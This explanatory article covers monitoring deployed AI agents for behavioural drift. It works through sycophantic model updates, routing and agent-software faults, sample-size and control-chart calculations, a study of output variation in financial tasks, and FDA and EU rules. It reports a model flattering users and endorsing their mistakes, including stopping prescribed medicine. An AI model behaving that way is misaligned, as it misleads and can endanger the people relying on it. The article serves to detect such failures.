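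OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. A simple test could have used 100 conversations in which a user announces a plan to stop a prescribed medicine, insists on a false claim or looks for support in a quarrel. Evaluators would run the same conversations on the old and new versions and count how often each one endorsed the user's mistake. If the rate had risen from 10% to 25%, the test would have had about an 80% chance of detecting the increase. These rates are invented, as OpenAI gave none, but a change that became obvious over one weekend was probably large.

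A hospital that relied on ChatGPT could not have run this probe before the release. Even weekly tests might have come too late, and tests on Wednesday 23 and 30 April would have missed the whole episode.

A failed test also needs to be able to stop a release. At the time of the update, OpenAI used its measures of hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. Afterwards it promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over behavioural problems, even when user trials look good. This would in effect set a minimum standard for each of these behaviours.

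### Less flattery, more errors

Correcting one behaviour can make others worse. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model in ChatGPT's free version, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae reports that the updated model made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. Its scores on OpenAI's health tests also fell.

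| Measure | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of an answer (characters) | 3,361 | 2,970 |
| HealthBench (general health questions) | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.7 | 48.7 |

The three-point drop on the mental health test is unlikely to be noise. The new version's score has a standard error of about 0.97 points. If the old score was equally precise, the drop is a little over twice its own standard error.

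OpenAI gave no comparative figures for flattery, so a clinic could see some of what the change made worse but not how much it reduced flattery. A clinic that retested only for flattery would have recorded an improvement and missed what got worse. Clinics should therefore repeat the whole profile after any update.

Vendors now publish more about such updates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which accompanied the 7 October versions, covers topics including invented facts, deception and obedience to restrictions.

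### When the model stays the same

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing fault that reduced quality without any change of model. From 5 August 2025, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 were sent to servers meant for much longer inputs. The fault affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August a routine change to the distribution of traffic increased the share of misrouted requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour.

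Two more faults followed in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other sometimes removed the most likely next word from the model's options. It came from a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip. The same request could work once and fail the next time.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late in the month. Its tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

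Customers using the same model could have had different experiences depending on their supplier. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Follow-up requests also tended to return to the same server, so the fault could recur throughout one conversation and miss others. A hospital should therefore send its probes through the supplier it uses for real work, and spread them over many sessions and times of day.

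A similar incident in 2026 involved the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding agent to three changes:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort to make the agent faster. It reversed this on 7 April after users complained.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug that made the agent forget its earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for over an hour. It fixed the bug on 10 April.
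- On 16 April it told the agent to write less, including a limit of 100 words for most final answers. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Companies that called the models directly, without this software, were unaffected. Ordinary tests were likely to miss the memory bug because it appeared only after an idle hour. Another change hid the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. A law firm whose lawyers leave an agent open over lunch should include that pause in its tests.

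### Four sources of drift

The agent's owner needs to know what has changed, because each source of drift calls for a different remedy.

| What changed | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The sycophantic GPT-4o update | Run the same probes on the old and new versions |
| Its surroundings | Misrouted requests, or a lower default effort | Run the same version with the original settings or through another supplier |
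| Its users | More people asking for personal advice | Compare recent requests with those used for the original profile |
| The test | A wrongly configured evaluation | Repeat the test on a version known to be unchanged |

In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI also noted that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier. Flattery that does little harm in a conversation about holiday plans can be dangerous when someone is deciding whether to stop medical treatment. A change in how people use a model can therefore raise the risk even if the model's behaviour stays the same.

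Changes in the test are easy to mistake for changes in the agent. In September 2026 OpenAI corrected its published HealthBench scores for GPT-6 Astra because it had configured the evaluation wrongly. OpenAI also introduced a harder set of safety tests when models approached the maximum score on the older ones. It built the new set around cases that its existing models handled badly, so a higher failure rate on it would not mean that the models had become less safe.

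Few published evaluations look for change over time. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 84 papers published between January 2023 and April 2025. It found that 83% used technical measures, which include speed and computing cost as well as correctness, and only 5%, or about four papers, examined behaviour over time. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues took their 83% and 5% figures from this review.

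These percentages are approximate at best. The review reports human-centred measures in 57% of industry papers and 34% of academic papers, but only 30% of all papers. The overall share can't be lower than the share in both groups, so some of the figures must be wrong or use a different base. The review also leaves out monitoring that companies keep private. But even if it missed several papers, studies of behaviour over time would be a small minority.

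### Building a monitoring system

Suppose a hospital has approved an agent that renews prescriptions and gives a wrong answer in 2% of probes. The hospital could monitor the agent as follows.

The hospital writes a set of probe cases and never changes them, so that a difference in results between months can't come from different questions. It runs them with the same software, instructions and supplier it uses for real renewals, and records all the settings. Some of the cases should be long or interrupted conversations.

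**A rotating set.** In case developers train on the fixed set, the hospital also keeps a second set and replaces its cases each month with new ones of the same kinds. If the agent keeps doing well on the fixed set but gets worse on the new cases, it may have memorised the fixed set. The new cases may also just be harder. The hospital can check this by running an older version of the agent on them, if the vendor still offers one.

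In a **silent trial**, a new version processes real requests before it takes over, while pharmacists do the work as usual. Its answers don't reach patients or the pharmacists on duty. Another pharmacist then judges the disagreements without knowing which answer came from the agent. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes a similar first stage, in which a system only observes and flags suspicious cases. The system could later make recommendations for staff to review and eventually take limited actions itself.

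A silent trial uses current requests, so it can expose problems that nobody thought of when writing the probes, such as mistakes on questions about a new drug. But it can't show how pharmacists would respond to the agent's advice, because they never see it. The planted errors described earlier test that better.

**Enough runs.** To detect a rise in the failure rate from p₁ to p₂, the number of runs needed in each period is roughly

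n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. For a rise from 2% to 4%, this is

7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.0004

or about 1,140 runs in each of the two periods. A rise from 2% to 10% needs only about 140 runs per period, while a rise from 2% to 3% needs about 3,800.

Faults that affect few requests are very hard to find this way. Suppose 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, as in Anthropic's case, and all of them fail. The hospital's failure rate would rise from 2% to about 2.8%, and the hospital would need about 6,000 runs per period to have the same chance of noticing the increase.

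Repeated runs of one case are not independent, just as the variants in the triage test were not. The hospital would do better to write several hundred cases and run each a few times than to write 20 cases and run each 57 times.

**A control chart.** Factories use control charts to distinguish real changes from ordinary variation. The hospital plots the failure rate each day and draws an upper limit at

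p + 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the normal failure rate and n the number of runs per day. With a normal rate of 2% and 200 runs a day, the limit is just under 5%, so ten failures in one day set off an alarm.

If the true rate doubled to 4%, the chart would have a 28% chance of raising an alarm on any one day and a 90% chance of raising one within a week. If the rate jumped to 10%, the chart would almost certainly detect it on the first day. Daily testing can therefore detect both a sudden change like the GPT-4o update and a smaller one that persists.

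Even if the agent's behaviour did not change, the chart would give a false alarm about once every 134 days. Eight such charts, each tracking an independent behaviour, would together give one about every 17 days. The hospital can reduce the disruption by repeating the probes straight after an alarm, but it should supervise the agent more closely until the results arrive.

**A rule for alarms.** The hospital should decide in advance what an alarm triggers. OpenAI's testers noticed a problem, but no rule said what should follow from their doubts, and the good numbers won. For the prescription agent, the rule might be:

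1. Pharmacists return to approving every renewal on the day of the alarm.
2. Staff repeat the probes, then run them on a reference version to rule out a fault in the test.
3. If the failures continue, staff look for changes in the model, its surroundings and its users.
4. The agent regains its independence only after it meets the original deployment criterion again.

Some failures should trigger the rule without any statistics. If the agent renews a controlled drug even once, the hospital should stop it immediately.

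The hospital also needs enough pharmacists to take over the work, because it may not be able to restore an earlier version as OpenAI did. A contract that guarantees access to a fixed version would help against unwanted updates, but would not have helped with Anthropic's server faults, which occurred while the model's name and version stayed the same.

### Ordinary variation in financial work

A bank must know how much an agent's answers normally vary before it can recognise drift. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) measured this variation for five models on financial tasks. The paper uses "drift" to mean differences between repeated runs, not change over time.

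The models answered questions about the annual reports of three large banks, turned requests into database queries and wrote client messages in a fixed format. The researchers ran each task 16 times with the randomness setting at zero and counted how many outputs were identical.

| Model | Questions about annual reports | Database queries | Client messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
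| Granite 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56.3% | 100% | 87.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Raising the randomness setting slightly reduced Qwen's consistency on the annual reports from 100% to 56.3%, while its database queries stayed identical. A bank that changed this setting could easily think its vendor had changed the model.

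Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that banks should use small models for regulated work, but their evidence is thin. They tested only five models, all from different developers, so the effect of size can't be separated from other differences. With 16 runs, even a perfect score is compatible with a true rate as low as about 81%. The paper also cites research that attributes variation between runs mainly to how servers group requests, which engineers can correct. Both work at IBM, which makes the Granite models.

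Requiring identical wording is also stricter than most monitoring needs, because two answers can give the same figure in different words. The paper's second measure is more useful for a bank, because it counts a difference only if the cited documents change or a number moves by more than 5%. But a 5% tolerance would be too loose for a loan agent, which could misread an income of $50,000 as $52,000 without the error being counted.

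Khatchadourian and Franco recommend handing critical decisions over to human review when the variation exceeds a set limit. They also suggest requiring several runs to agree before the bank acts. Agreement between runs would help with random errors but not with a change like the GPT-4o update, which shifted the model's answers in one direction.

### Rules on change and monitoring

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise certain changes to a medical device in advance. In a *predetermined change control plan*, the manufacturer describes the intended changes, how it will test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Congress added these plans to the law in 2022, and the FDA issued its final guidance on them for AI devices in December 2024. A plan for a triage program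 might, for example, allow retraining on new patient records as long as the program still recognises a set share of emergencies.

This works well for changes that the manufacturer controls. It offers less protection if another company supplies the device's language model and changes it without notice. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use, including how to detect drift and what should trigger a response. The request created no new duties. The rules also apply only to medical devices, and the FDA has so far stayed out of Utah's prescription pilots.

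The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a monitoring plan and to collect and analyse data on how each system performs throughout its life. Organisations that use such a system must monitor it too, and must suspend its use and inform the provider if they have reason to think it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The high-risk list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, triage emergency patients, or help judges research and apply the law, but not a law firm's ordinary research assistant.

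The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the uses on that list. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A bank or hospital should check the amended text of the Act for the date that applies to its system.
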